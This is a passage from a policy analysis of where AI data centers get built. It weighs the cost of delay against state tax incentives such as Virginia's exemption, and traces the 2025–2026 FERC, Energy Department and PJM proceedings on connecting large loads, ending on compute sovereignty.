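If a year's delay costs $543 million and the loss builds up evenly, typical state incentives are worth about seven months of delay:

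338 / 543 × 12 = 7.5 months

The table's figure for a six-month delay implies slightly less than six months because the model discounts by whole years, which makes its results for shorter periods uneven.

Most of the cost of delay comes from receiving money later. At a 6 percent discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late loses about $566 million in value, which is close to the model's estimate. The loss could be larger for a company that trains its own AI, because the estimate counts only the rent the chips would earn. Getting the chips a year earlier might also let the company release a better AI model before its competitors do.

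### Time to power in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Their estimates for most of the other countries fall between two and three years.

The US figure is the average of two estimates: 18 months for sites that start on gas turbines and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid. In 20 US projects tracked by the research group Epoch AI, the averages were 13 and 25 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added five months to each because they expect future projects to wait longer.

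The 18-month gap between the United States and Germany is worth far more than any state tax break in the model. Another year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

Energy rules affect how long new power plants take to connect to the grid. The Texas grid operator lets plants connect before it has finished upgrading the lines around them, and cuts their output when the lines are overloaded. Plants there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the country.

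### Where the model is weak

The estimates for other countries are based on few projects. India's grid figure comes mainly from two data centers built by one company, and the UAE's depends largely on a forecast for a campus still under construction. The model also relies mostly on public data, while much of companies' cost information is private.

The model counts time only after a developer has its main permits and a source of power, so it leaves out most zoning fights and moratoriums. Its US figure also assumes a place like Texas rather than Massachusetts. The model is therefore of little use for estimating how long local opposition delays projects.

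The model also excludes frontier-scale sites. The largest cluster that Epoch AI tracked in March 2026 drew about a gigawatt, ten times as much as the modeled site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that most costs grow in proportion to size. That is reasonable for chips and buildings, but finding a gigawatt of spare power in one place is probably more than ten times as hard as finding 100 megawatts. If so, access to power matters even more for frontier compute than it does in the model.

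The assumption that revenue is the same in every country is more damaging. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, while a year's delay lowers it by only 5.5 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud companies' prices for an older type of chip and found most countries within a 10 percent band, with South Korea 23 percent higher. Differences of that size could reorder the whole ranking. They matter much less to a company choosing between two US states, since it can serve the same customers from either.

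Tax incentives can decide between two US states when the sites could open at nearly the same time. If opening three months earlier is worth $178 million, but only the slower site comes with $338 million in tax incentives, the company would do better to take the incentives and wait. A very large subsidy can also matter between countries. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday that could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, and on optimistic assumptions it would put India ahead of the United States.

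### How a state sales tax exemption works

States usually attach conditions to the sales tax exemptions they offer data centers. Virginia's exemption is especially well documented because it has been studied repeatedly by the legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC).

Virginia's state, local and regional sales taxes come to 6 percent or more in many areas. At 6 percent, a company with a sales tax exemption saves $60 million when it buys $1 billion of servers. It saves again whenever it replaces them, typically every three to five years. The exemption also covers generators and cooling equipment.

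To qualify for the tax exemption, a company must generally invest $150 million in a data center and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. It signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency and can start buying tax-free before it meets these targets, but it must repay the tax if it misses them.

JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) reports that about 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption, which saved companies $928 million in fiscal year 2023. The state's share of that was $683 million. Virginia's next-largest business incentive cost $74 million.

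Competition between states helped create the exemption. Virginia passed a narrow version in 2008 to attract one data center. It passed a broader one in 2010, partly because North Carolina had just won large projects from Google and Apple, according to JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019). Virginia's response to its neighbor differs from the pattern for ethanol subsidies, where Skidmore and colleagues found no sign that states were responding to their neighbors. By 2024, 34 states had a data center exemption and four more had no sales tax.

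Most states offer an exemption like Virginia's, so it can't explain why Virginia has far more data centers than any other state. It also can't explain where in Virginia companies build, because it applies statewide and 80 percent of the state's data center industry is in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties. Those counties had federal customers nearby, an early internet exchange, good fiber connections, cheap power and available land.

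In 2020 Virginia lowered the requirements for its data center tax exemption to 10 jobs and $75 million in economically distressed areas, but very few data centers used the lower requirements. Many of these areas lack high-voltage lines or large flat sites. The low uptake is only limited evidence against subsidies' influence on siting, because the change helped only small projects. A large data center would have met the old requirements anyway and saved the same tax in Loudoun.

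A state that gave up its exemption while others kept theirs might still lose data center business. Of the main US data center markets, only those in California and northern New Jersey lack an exemption, and JLARC considers both small given how close they are to large cities and major technology or finance companies. Those markets may also be small for other reasons, such as expensive land.

### Virginia's 90 percent estimate

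JLARC estimated in 2019 that Virginia's tax exemption was responsible for up to 90 percent of the economic activity of the data centers that used it. If that is right, Virginia would have had few of these projects without the exemption.

To produce the estimate, researchers at the University of Virginia, working for JLARC, first calculated that the exemption was worth 21 percent of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years. They then used a scale developed by the economist Timothy Bartik, which converts the size of an incentive into the share of business activity it probably attracted. They did not observe companies choosing sites with and without an exemption. JLARC acknowledged that this method leaves out other reasons for choosing a site and that nobody can verify executives' motives.

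Most research on business incentives finds much smaller effects. In a 2018 review of 30 studies, Bartik concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them. Virginia's estimate is higher mainly because its exemption was so large compared with the data centers' costs, so the researchers were probably applying the scale to a much bigger incentive than most of those it was based on.

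JLARC credited the exemption with 7,665 private-sector jobs a year between 2010 and 2017, assuming that it caused 90 percent of the activity. If the exemption caused 25 percent, the figure would be roughly 2,100.

All the industry representatives JLARC interviewed in 2019 said the exemption tipped the balance between sites with similar costs. In George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022), industry experts and observers expected many developers to stop considering Virginia without it. Companies that save hundreds of millions of dollars a year have an obvious reason to say this, but the Carnegie model also implies that the exemption would tip the balance between two sites that could open at about the same time.

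The 2019 estimate is probably too high for today's AI data centers because it covers a period before the AI boom, when the tax break was large relative to what a data center cost to run. In the Carnegie model, state incentives are worth only about 3 percent of an AI site's lifetime value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that when profits are high enough, all costs matter less and access to a large power supply decides where companies build. By 2024 JLARC was more cautious, calling the exemption's importance "impossible to precisely determine."

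Even a subsidy that attracts investment can lose money for the government that pays for it. JLARC estimates that Virginia gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar of the exemption. Counties do much better because they tax the buildings and equipment, and Loudoun gets 31 percent of its revenue from data centers. Local officials may therefore favor an exemption that costs the state far more than it costs their counties.

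### What studies of clustering can separate

Data centers cluster where there are already data centers, power lines and tax breaks. A study would have to measure all of these to determine which matters most. Three recent studies use large datasets, but none measures all three factors.

Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, compared data center floor area with new generating capacity in 3,005 counties from 2010 to 2024. Counties where floor area grew tended to add slightly more generation. Each 2.7-fold increase in floor area was associated with about 3 more megawatts of new capacity, or 2 after Ma limited the influence of extreme values.

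Ma mainly asks whether data centers lead to new power plants. The study finds no unusual growth in generation before a county's first data center, which Ma takes as evidence that power did not attract the data center. But a developer could choose a county for its existing spare capacity or transmission lines, and neither would show up as a new plant. Ma has no measure of subsidies. Only one part of the analysis accounts for data centers built before 2010, and most of the estimates in that part are very imprecise.

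*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on company documents. The researchers used language models to search corporate reports, policy papers and news from 2015 to 2025, and rated what matters to six companies when they choose sites. In the results, Microsoft and Oracle follow favorable regulation and tax incentives, while Google and Meta look for renewable energy and good network connections. This is useful evidence of how companies explain their choices, but it can't distinguish a tax break that changed a decision from one that a company praised after deciding to build anyway.

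*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the locations of 12,445 data center clusters to calculate where companies should build by 2030. Its model's listed inputs include power lines, gas networks, fiber, water, land and the cost of borrowing, but not subsidies. The paper projects that 10 to 15 percent of the world's data centers will still be waiting for a connection in 2030 if computing stays where demand is now. Sending the work to places with more energy, such as Canada and the Nordic countries, could bring more than 95 percent of that delayed capacity online.

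In their model, construction costs also fall by 44 to 47 percent. One reason companies haven't already moved may be that construction is a small part of the total cost. Buildings, cooling and electrical systems make up only about 20 percent of the initial cost of an AI data center, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, so the saving would be about 9 percent of the whole. Existing staff, suppliers and customers could easily be worth that much.

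A better test would compare similar sites on either side of a state border before and after one state adopted an exemption. It would also need to measure how much spare power each site had and how many data centers were already nearby.

### What companies would lobby for

If speed is worth more than tax breaks, companies should put much of their political effort into getting approvals sooner. They might seek an earlier place in the line for a grid connection, a quicker air permit or an exemption from a review. Higdon (2026) argues in ProMarket that the large incentive packages of a few years ago now matter less than access to power, which has become the main constraint. Higdon runs an organization that promotes industrial zones with shared power supplies, and so has a stake in that argument, but the Carnegie model supports it.

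Some of these favors leave nobody worse off. If an agency hires more engineers and reviews every application in half the time, all the applicants gain. But suppose a utility has 100 megawatts to spare and gives it to a data center instead of a factory that applied first. The data center gains perhaps a year, worth about half a billion dollars, and the factory has to wait. The company has obtained a transfer through policy, as it would have with a subsidy, even though no money has changed hands.

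Favors of this kind are harder to detect than tax breaks. A state can add up the sales tax it waived, as Virginia does, but an earlier place in line does not appear in any budget. Showing capture would require the original order of applications, the reasons for any change, and a record of who asked for it.

Charging data center developers for a place in line for power would leave officials with less to give away. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center power requests disappear when developers have to pay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest letting companies trade places in line, so that those with the most to gain could buy earlier ones. Companies can already buy access to power by buying former industrial sites. Higdon reports that the owner of a closed aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, sold the site to TeraWulf for conversion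 into a data center.

Governments have begun to openly offer developers ways to build data centres faster. The United Kingdom promises grid connections up to five years sooner, along with discounted electricity, in its AI Growth Zones. France has identified 12 sites where it has already dealt with land permits. These programs could help the public if officials choose sites with spare power, but they also give landowners and developers a reason to lobby over which sites are chosen.

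Companies' requests only partly fit the prediction. OpenAI's 2024 proposal for special zones was about faster permits. But companies still press regulators for lower rates and use tax exemptions wherever they can, since a company can seek both a faster permit and $338 million.

### On-site gas and the Memphis turbines

Developers can most easily avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an analysis by the research firm Cleanview, which found that developers of about 30 percent of planned US data centers expect to use on-site power. Most operators see it as a temporary source until they can connect to the grid, because it costs more than grid power and large turbines now take two to three years or more to deliver. But even a doubling of turbine prices would cost the modeled site less than a three-month delay would.

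This calculation leaves out harm to neighbors and the climate. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides as well as carbon dioxide. One gas plant being built for a Google data center in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. An air permit is supposed to limit the local harm, so a company that avoids or delays the permit gains time partly by exposing its neighbors to pollution that the permit might have limited.

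xAI did this in Memphis, Tennessee, at its first large AI cluster, Colossus. The company brought in mobile gas generators and ran turbines there before it had formal air permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the turbines at Colossus at roughly 460 megawatts and regard the case as unusual.

A rough calculation shows why xAI might have been unwilling to wait. If the site needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses, as the IEA estimates for on-site gas, 460 megawatts of turbines could support a load of about 270 to 350 megawatts. In the Carnegie model, each month of delay costs about $45 million per 100 megawatts of load, so waiting would have cost xAI about $120 million to $160 million a month. The real figure could be quite different, since xAI used different chips from those in the Carnegie model and trained its own AI models on them.

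The local health department, which issues air permits in Memphis, treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need a permit during their first year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents, argued that the Clean Air Act required permits from the start. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

The case resembles corrosive capture through lax enforcement. The benefit to xAI and the harm to people who live nearby are clear, but evidence of whether the company influenced officials is missing. Officials may have accepted xAI's reading of the rules because the company pressed them to, because they wanted the project, or because they thought mobile turbines were exempt. Correspondence from before the turbines arrived would help show which.

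Other developers got quick approval without running turbines first. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its initial permit for on-site turbines within two weeks of applying. In Indiana, construction of a large data center for Amazon and Anthropic went ahead while officials were still working on its air permit, and nearly 500 megawatts were running within 18 months. States with fast procedures can attract projects even if no company has lobbied for those procedures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge, however, that faster reviews may miss environmental problems.

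### Utility priority in the UAE

If speed decides where companies build, the UAE should gain a large advantage from its power to put AI projects first at state-owned utilities.

In the Carnegie model, a site in the UAE is worth only 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, or about $350 million. The UAE is two months faster, which accounts for about $90 million to $120 million of that. The rest presumably comes from lower taxes and other costs. The United States would overtake the UAE in the model if a typical US project took nine months less.

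Even the two-month lead is uncertain. It depends largely on Epoch AI's forecast that the 1.4-gigawatt first phase of Stargate UAE, where construction began in mid-2025, will be complete around January 2028. Until then, it will be hard to tell how much time a project saves by getting priority from the utilities.

War can also cancel the advantage. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues added a six-month delay, war insurance and higher construction costs to the model, the UAE fell 1.7 percent below the United States. With a one-year delay and even higher costs, it fell to sixth place.

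The idea of capture fits the UAE poorly because government and industry overlap so much. The government has made AI a national goal, owns the utilities and invests in data centers through the fund MGX. A foreign company still has to win over senior officials, but once they agree, it has little need to influence the utility. This is closer to Brazil in the 1970s, when the military government wanted ethanol and made Petrobras buy it. Other customers may wait longer for power as a result, and they have far less opportunity to object than in an American rate case.

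## Whether federal or state regulators decide who is connected

In the UAE, a senior official can tell a state-owned utility which project to connect first. In the United States, Congress has divided authority over electricity between FERC and the states, and data centers connected directly to the transmission grid fall close to the boundary. Since October 2025, the Energy Department, FERC, the states and the grid operators have disagreed about who sets the terms for these customers.

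### The legal line

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate retail sales, power plants and local distribution lines. A home's connection is clearly under state jurisdiction, since the home buys power at retail and connects to local lines. A 500-megawatt data center also buys at retail, but it connects to high-voltage transmission lines, as a power plant does, and may force their owner to upgrade them. The cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates.

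The Supreme Court has not settled who controls such a connection. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), it upheld FERC's authority over transmission that retail customers buy separately from their power. Many customers buy the two together at a single price. FERC had chosen to leave this bundled service to the states, and the Court accepted that choice without deciding whether FERC could have claimed authority over it too.

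For a data center in PJM, authority now divides roughly as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a data center can use the land | Local government, within state law |
| Which companies may sell it power, and on what terms | The state |
| Whether the grid can serve it, and with which upgrades | The owner of the lines, increasingly under FERC's rules |
| What its utility pays for transmission | FERC |
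| How a power plant on the site connects to the interstate grid | FERC |
| Whether it loses power before other customers in a shortage | The state, under FERC's October 2026 ruling |

In practice the companies that own the lines have had the most say. In PJM, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the transmission owner uses its own study methods and adds any upgrades to its local plan. PJM then checks only that the upgrades do "no harm" to the wider grid. A new power plant, by contrast, goes through PJM's own three-phase study and must pay for upgrades that nobody would have built without it.

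### The Energy Department's directive

The energy secretary can't make FERC adopt a rule, but can propose one and set a deadline for a decision. On October 23, 2025, Secretary Chris Wright used this power to propose federal terms for connecting customers of 20 megawatts or more to the transmission grid. Developers would pay standard deposits, and engineers would study new loads together with new power plants. Each customer would pay the full cost of the upgrades to the shared grid that it needed.

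The department reasoned that FERC already treats connecting a power plant as part of transmission service, and that a large customer uses the same lines. State regulators objected that this would extend FERC's regulation to retail service. Nearly 175 parties filed more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to the law firm White & Case's guide to what followed, *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

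The proposal offered data center companies a single national procedure in place of dozens of local ones, but it would also have charged them for grid upgrades that other customers often help pay for.

### Data centers beside power plants

FERC's first major order on the subject came out of an earlier complaint by Constellation, the nuclear plant owner, that PJM lacked rules for plants supplying data centers on their own sites, an arrangement called co-location. On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's terms were unjust and unreasonable. It found that the lack of rules had led to unequal treatment, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in its Tariff*.

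FERC told PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service for customers who can limit what they take from the grid. Suppose a 500-megawatt data center gets 400 megawatts from the plant next door. Under the first kind, its utility could reserve 100 megawatts of firm service instead of 500. If the plant failed, the data center could still draw only 100 megawatts from the grid, so it would have to use its own generators or shut down most of its computers. The second kind would be non-firm, meaning the grid operator could interrupt it. The third would let a customer start on interruptible power while it waited for upgrades.

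The order also restricted netting, which under PJM's old rules let a site that used 500 megawatts and generated 450 count as a 50-megawatt customer when PJM calculated transmission charges. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) found that this shifted costs to others and left PJM planning for too little generation. FERC later limited netting to 50 megawatts of load at one location, not counting backup generators, according to the National Law Review.

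Constellation got the rules it wanted, but not all the terms it wanted. An existing plant cannot withdraw its capacity from the grid until the upgrades needed to replace that capacity are in service, and its owner must pay for those upgrades, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. States kept exclusive authority over retail rates, plant siting and the generation mix, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

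Eight months after the order, PJM had still not finished turning it into working rules. FERC sent back part of PJM's first attempt in April 2026. In June, FERC set terms for the new services but ordered further changes, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). In August, PJM asked for another 90 days to finish.

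### Six orders instead of a national rule

On June 18, 2026, FERC responded to the Energy Department by issuing a separate order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates, while leaving the proposed national rule pending. Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* reports that the commission's chair, Laura Swett, preferred this approach largely because it was faster. The orders did not cover utilities outside those regions, such as Utah's.

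FERC did not claim general authority over the connection of retail customers. Its claim was narrower, and it rested on a short chain of reasoning:

1. A study determines which upgrades the grid needs before a utility can serve a large load.
2. The cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates.
3. FERC regulates transmission rates and the practices that directly affect them.
4. FERC can therefore regulate the study.

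The customer in this reasoning is usually the utility, which takes transmission service on the data center's behalf. FERC can therefore regulate how engineers study the utility's request, while the state continues to regulate the utility's service to the data center.

FERC set its threshold at 50 megawatts, compared with the department's 20, and applied it only to sites connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Studies should take 60 to 90 days. Applicants would have to disclose similar requests they had made elsewhere, which should help forecasters avoid counting the same data center twice.

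FERC also departed from the department's simple rule that customers pay for all upgrades. It proposed that the utility serving a data center guarantee a minimum payment toward the cost of the grid, backed by financial security. The utility would owe the money even if the data center never opened. Security that the developer had already posted under a state-approved contract could count, so the developer would not have to post it twice. FERC left the size of the guarantee open and asked for suggestions.

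Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, wrote that FERC had not gone as far as the Trump administration wanted. Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reported that consumer advocates from five states thought FERC had not done enough for ratepayers, because it had not dealt with how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades.

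Commissioner Judy Chang hoped the states would be reassured that FERC had not claimed broad authority, but Commissioner David LaCerte warned them that FERC would use more of its power over transmission "if our hand is forced."

### Three ways to connect a large load sooner

Regulators and grid operators have been choosing among three designs, which can also work in combination.

Under **interruptible service**, a customer connects before the region has enough power plants or lines to serve it at all times, and accepts cuts when supplies run short. Suppose PJM's other customers need 150 gigawatts on a hot evening, new data centers need another 10, and only 155 are available. If everyone shared the shortage equally, each would lose about 3 percent. With interruptible service, the data centers would lose half their power and nobody else would lose any. The design requires no new plants, but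 the data center's owner must pay for backup power or lose computing time.

Under "bring your own" generation, the developer pays for new supply to match its demand, but not all the power that developers buy is new. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy 890 megawatts for 20 years from Constellation, which will add that capacity by upgrading 11 nuclear units. The companies also signed a separate deal for 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants, according to Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter. Only the upgrades, a quarter of the total, add to the region's supply. The last of that new capacity isn't expected until the end of 2032, so a data center that opens in 2028 will need power from elsewhere in the meantime.

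In a joint study, engineers examine a new load and a new power plant together. If they study a 500-megawatt data center and a nearby 500-megawatt plant separately, they may find that the lines into the area are too small for the data center and the lines out are too small for the plant. A joint study might show that neither upgrade is needed, as long as the data center can cut back when the plant is down. FERC wants faster studies for pairs that are no more than two substations apart. Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, already offers a 90-day study for large loads with matching generation.

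### FERC rejects PJM's plan

PJM needed some version of these designs quickly. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. In its July 2026 capacity auction, PJM bought 6.8 gigawatts less than it needs for 2028–29, and only 525 megawatts of the capacity it bought was new.

The White House and 13 governors, who had pressed PJM in January to buy new capacity, asked it to make an emergency purchase by September. They wanted the cost to fall on utilities serving new data centers that had neither bought new capacity nor agreed to have their power interrupted. PJM filed its plan on July 31. On September 29 FERC accepted the basic design, including an average price cap of $555 per megawatt-day, but suspended it until February 28, 2027 while it considers who should pay. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM had been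 due to start taking offers the day after FERC's order.

PJM's second filing, on August 13, proposed to combine interruptible service with "bring your own" generation. From June 2027, new loads of 50 megawatts or more without their own new capacity would be among the first to lose power in an emergency. PJM would also stop buying capacity for these customers, starting with the auction for 2029–30.

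The second provision could have been worth a great deal to households. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts in its July auction, so each $10 reduction in the daily price would save buyers about $505 million a year:

138,318 × $10 × 365 = $505 million

In August, Maryland's consumer advocate, David Lapp, asked PJM to confirm that it could still adjust the next auction once it knew more about large loads, according to a reply from PJM's chief executive, Mills (2026).

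FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, keeping only the 50-megawatt definition and a registry of large loads. According to Gayed, it objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed," which is a matter for the states. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory.

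The reasoning follows from the distinction FERC had drawn in June. A utility may choose interruptible transmission service for a customer willing to be cut off, whereas PJM's plan would have imposed interruptions on any new large customer that didn't bring its own supply. But the distinction is less clear than it sounds, because PJM would have notified utilities, which would then have reduced their customers' demand, according to the American Public Power Association. FERC's own minimum payment would also reach data centers indirectly, since utilities would normally pass the charge on.

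The ruling left a practical problem because PJM runs a single grid for 13 states, and a shortage in one can affect the others. If Virginia lets its data centers keep running during an emergency, a state that makes its own shut down may be saving power for Virginia. States could solve this by agreeing on common rules, but each would have a reason to wait for the others to adopt them first.

### The November filings

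On November 16 the grid operators filed their answers to the June orders. The answers were originally due in August, but FERC had offered extensions of up to 90 days, and the November date matches a full extension. In *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, Patel (2026) counts five operators that proposed major changes. PJM proposed its one-year joint review of loads and power plants, while others emphasized flexible demand, "bring your own" capacity and clearer information about costs, as Howland reported.

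A year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for large loads, though PJM's study would also cover generation. A joint review could still save time overall if it keeps a data center from waiting for a power plant in a separate queue. But it could delay a developer whose load would have needed no upgrades.

FERC gave operators considerable influence over the result by letting them propose their own terms. It can reject a proposal, as it did PJM's, but the operator then writes the next one. FERC can also impose its own terms after finding the existing ones unlawful. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that LaCerte said FERC would do so if the operators failed.

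### Who got what they asked for

| Group | What it wanted | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Federal terms for loads of 20 MW or more, which would pay for all upgrades | Federal rules for studies of loads from 50 MW, with a minimum payment still to be set |
| Cloud companies | Faster, more predictable studies | A 60- to 90-day target, along with demands for security and disclosure |
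| Constellation | Rules for supplying data centers on its sites | Rules, but with charges and conditions |
| Transmission owners | More time to write the new terms | A continued role in carrying out the studies |
| State regulators | No federal control of retail service | FERC upheld their authority in June and October |
| Governors and the White House | An emergency purchase by September, charged mainly to utilities serving new data centers | Design accepted, but suspended over who pays |
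| PJM | Power to interrupt new large loads first | Rejected |
| Consumer advocates | Protection from the cost of upgrades and extra capacity | Largely undecided |

The cloud companies did not all want the same thing. FERC cited Microsoft, among others, on study delays. A company with its own power supply might welcome a "bring your own" rule that would slow down a competitor without its own supply. There is no sign in the table that any single group controlled the outcome.

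### Capture, pressure or independence

A case for capture would start with the October ruling, which spared data centers from being cut off first and kept their demand in the capacity auction. Keeping that demand in the auction benefits the owners of existing power plants, whom Gayed lists first among the winners. Households lost a possible reduction in their bills.

But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that the industry caused the decision. FERC had explained its view of state authority in June, eight weeks before PJM filed the plan, so commissioners are less likely to have invented the principle to help data centers. However, PJM had been discussing compulsory interruptions since January, and they could have foreseen the conflict. Other decisions went against the industry. FERC restricted netting, made owners of existing plants pay for upgrades and proposed that utilities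 put up security for data centers.

Pressure from the executive explains the timing of FERC's decisions better than their content. FERC was already working on co-location when Wright sent his directive, but the directive put all large loads on its agenda. In April 2026 FERC agreed that the need for reform was urgent, and the six orders followed in June. It then declined to claim the broad authority Wright had offered and set a higher threshold. In 2017 an earlier energy secretary, Rick Perry, used the same power to propose extra payments for coal and nuclear plants, and FERC unanimously rejected the proposal.

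The administration also wasn't simply serving the industry. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department made a rare filing at FERC in October 2026. The filing supported tracking delayed and canceled projects so that PJM could charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible. This looks more like politicians trying to speed up construction without being blamed for higher bills.

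So far, FERC appears to have accepted the president's agenda but kept to its own reading of the law. A broad claim of federal authority would have made state lawsuits likely, and a loss in court could have undone years of work, so FERC's restraint may owe as much to caution as to independence. The decisions on upgrade costs and the emergency purchase will be a harder test of that independence, because each will determine which groups pay billions of dollars.

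### Repeated discretion at EPA and FERC

The EPA can similarly favor one group over another each time it sets biofuel volumes or decides on small-refinery exemptions. An agency that repeatedly decides the same question seems likely to attract more lobbying than a fixed rule would, depending on how easy each decision is to influence.

A rule worth $100 million a year to an industry is worth $1 billion over ten years, ignoring interest. If lobbying raises the chance of getting the rule for all ten years by 5 percentage points, the lobbying is worth up to $50 million. If an agency instead makes a new decision each year, and lobbying has the same effect each time, the lobbying is worth up to $5 million a year, or the same $50 million over ten years. Yearly decisions increase the total only if they are easier to sway than a statute. For example, if lobbying raises the chance by 10 points each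 year, the total doubles to $100 million.

Fewer people take part in an agency's decision than in an act of Congress, fewer voters notice it, and the losers have less time to organize before the next decision. But a group that loses at an agency one year can try again, while a bad statute may last for decades.

The biofuel program also shows that fixed numbers don't remove discretion. When a rule is impossible to follow, companies lobby over its exceptions instead, as refiners and biofuel producers did over EPA's waivers and exemptions while Congress's fixed schedule was still in force.

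A good test would compare spending on biofuel lobbying before and after 2022, when EPA gained more freedom to set volumes, though federal lobbying reports don't separate that spending from other lobbying.

FERC's discretion is probably harder to exploit in private than EPA's. In contested cases, FERC's rules forbid parties from lobbying commissioners off the record, and it must answer the main arguments in the public file when it issues a decision. EPA decides exemption petitions partly on refineries' confidential financial data, so outsiders can't easily check whether a refinery really faced hardship. But FERC's openness mainly helps those who can afford to take part. White & Case warns that six simultaneous proceedings may limit meaningful participation. A state's consumer advocate may need to follow only one, but a national consumer group would need lawyers for all six, which Amazon or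 Microsoft can easily afford.

Fixed thresholds can also distort what companies build. The 75,000-barrel limit gives a refinery just below it a reason not to expand, and a 50-megawatt limit may encourage developers to plan 49-megawatt data centers. FERC anticipated that developers might split a site's load among several connections, so it counts all the connections at a single site together. A developer could still spread its computers over several sites, but this would not suit a company that wants one large cluster to train a frontier model.

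## Whether the location of compute decides who can govern AI

Training a frontier model on one large cluster requires billions of dollars of equipment at a fixed site, supplied by power lines or gas pipes that are hard to hide. Many governments hope that hosting such clusters will give them influence over AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting the buildout will shape who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it. But the company that owns the chips, the developer that uses them and the supplier that made them may each be under a different government's jurisdiction.

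### What a host government can do

A government can inspect, tax and license a building on its own soil, attach conditions to its permits, and have its power cut. International lawyers call this territorial jurisdiction. It doesn't depend on a treaty or on who owns the building, and local police and courts can enforce it.

The host also gains bargaining power once the owner has built. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, writing mainly about mines and oil fields. Before investing, a company can make countries compete for its mine, but afterward it can't move the mine elsewhere. Suppose a mine is worth $1 billion to its owner if it stays, and the owner could recover only $200 million by dismantling it and leaving. The host can then impose taxes or rules that cost the owner up to $800 million before leaving becomes the better choice.

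Data centers fit this pattern less well than mines. Most of an AI data center's initial cost is chips and servers, which the owner could ship out. Companies also replace this hardware every few years and could put the new chips in a different country. A government that seized a data center would own hardware that lost value every year and that it could not replace without the supplier's consent.

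A host government may have the most leverage before construction, when the developer is in a hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest trading faster approval for commitments on clean energy, the grid or taxes, and the same deal could include commitments about the AI itself. For example, President Biden's order on federal sites, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to help assess the security risks of models they developed there.

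### From chips to compute sovereignty

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave the standard account of governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are easy to detect, chips are physical goods that a government can count and withhold, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A government could therefore learn who is training large models, direct computing power toward uses it favors, or deny chips to anyone who breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

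Much of that argument concerns who supplies the chips rather than where they are. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate the two by asking how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examined nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market and found that who has sovereignty depends on which question is asked. A country whose data centers all belong to Amazon and run on Nvidia chips would score well on the first and poorly on the other two.

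Researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centers, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 had AI chips. They were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suited to training. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that measures based on where data is stored can overstate a country's control, which also depends on ownership and supply chains.

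*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines the goal as operational control, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, and check and act on those decisions. By this standard, a minister who can cut a data center's power but can't find out what it is computing has only part of what sovereignty requires.

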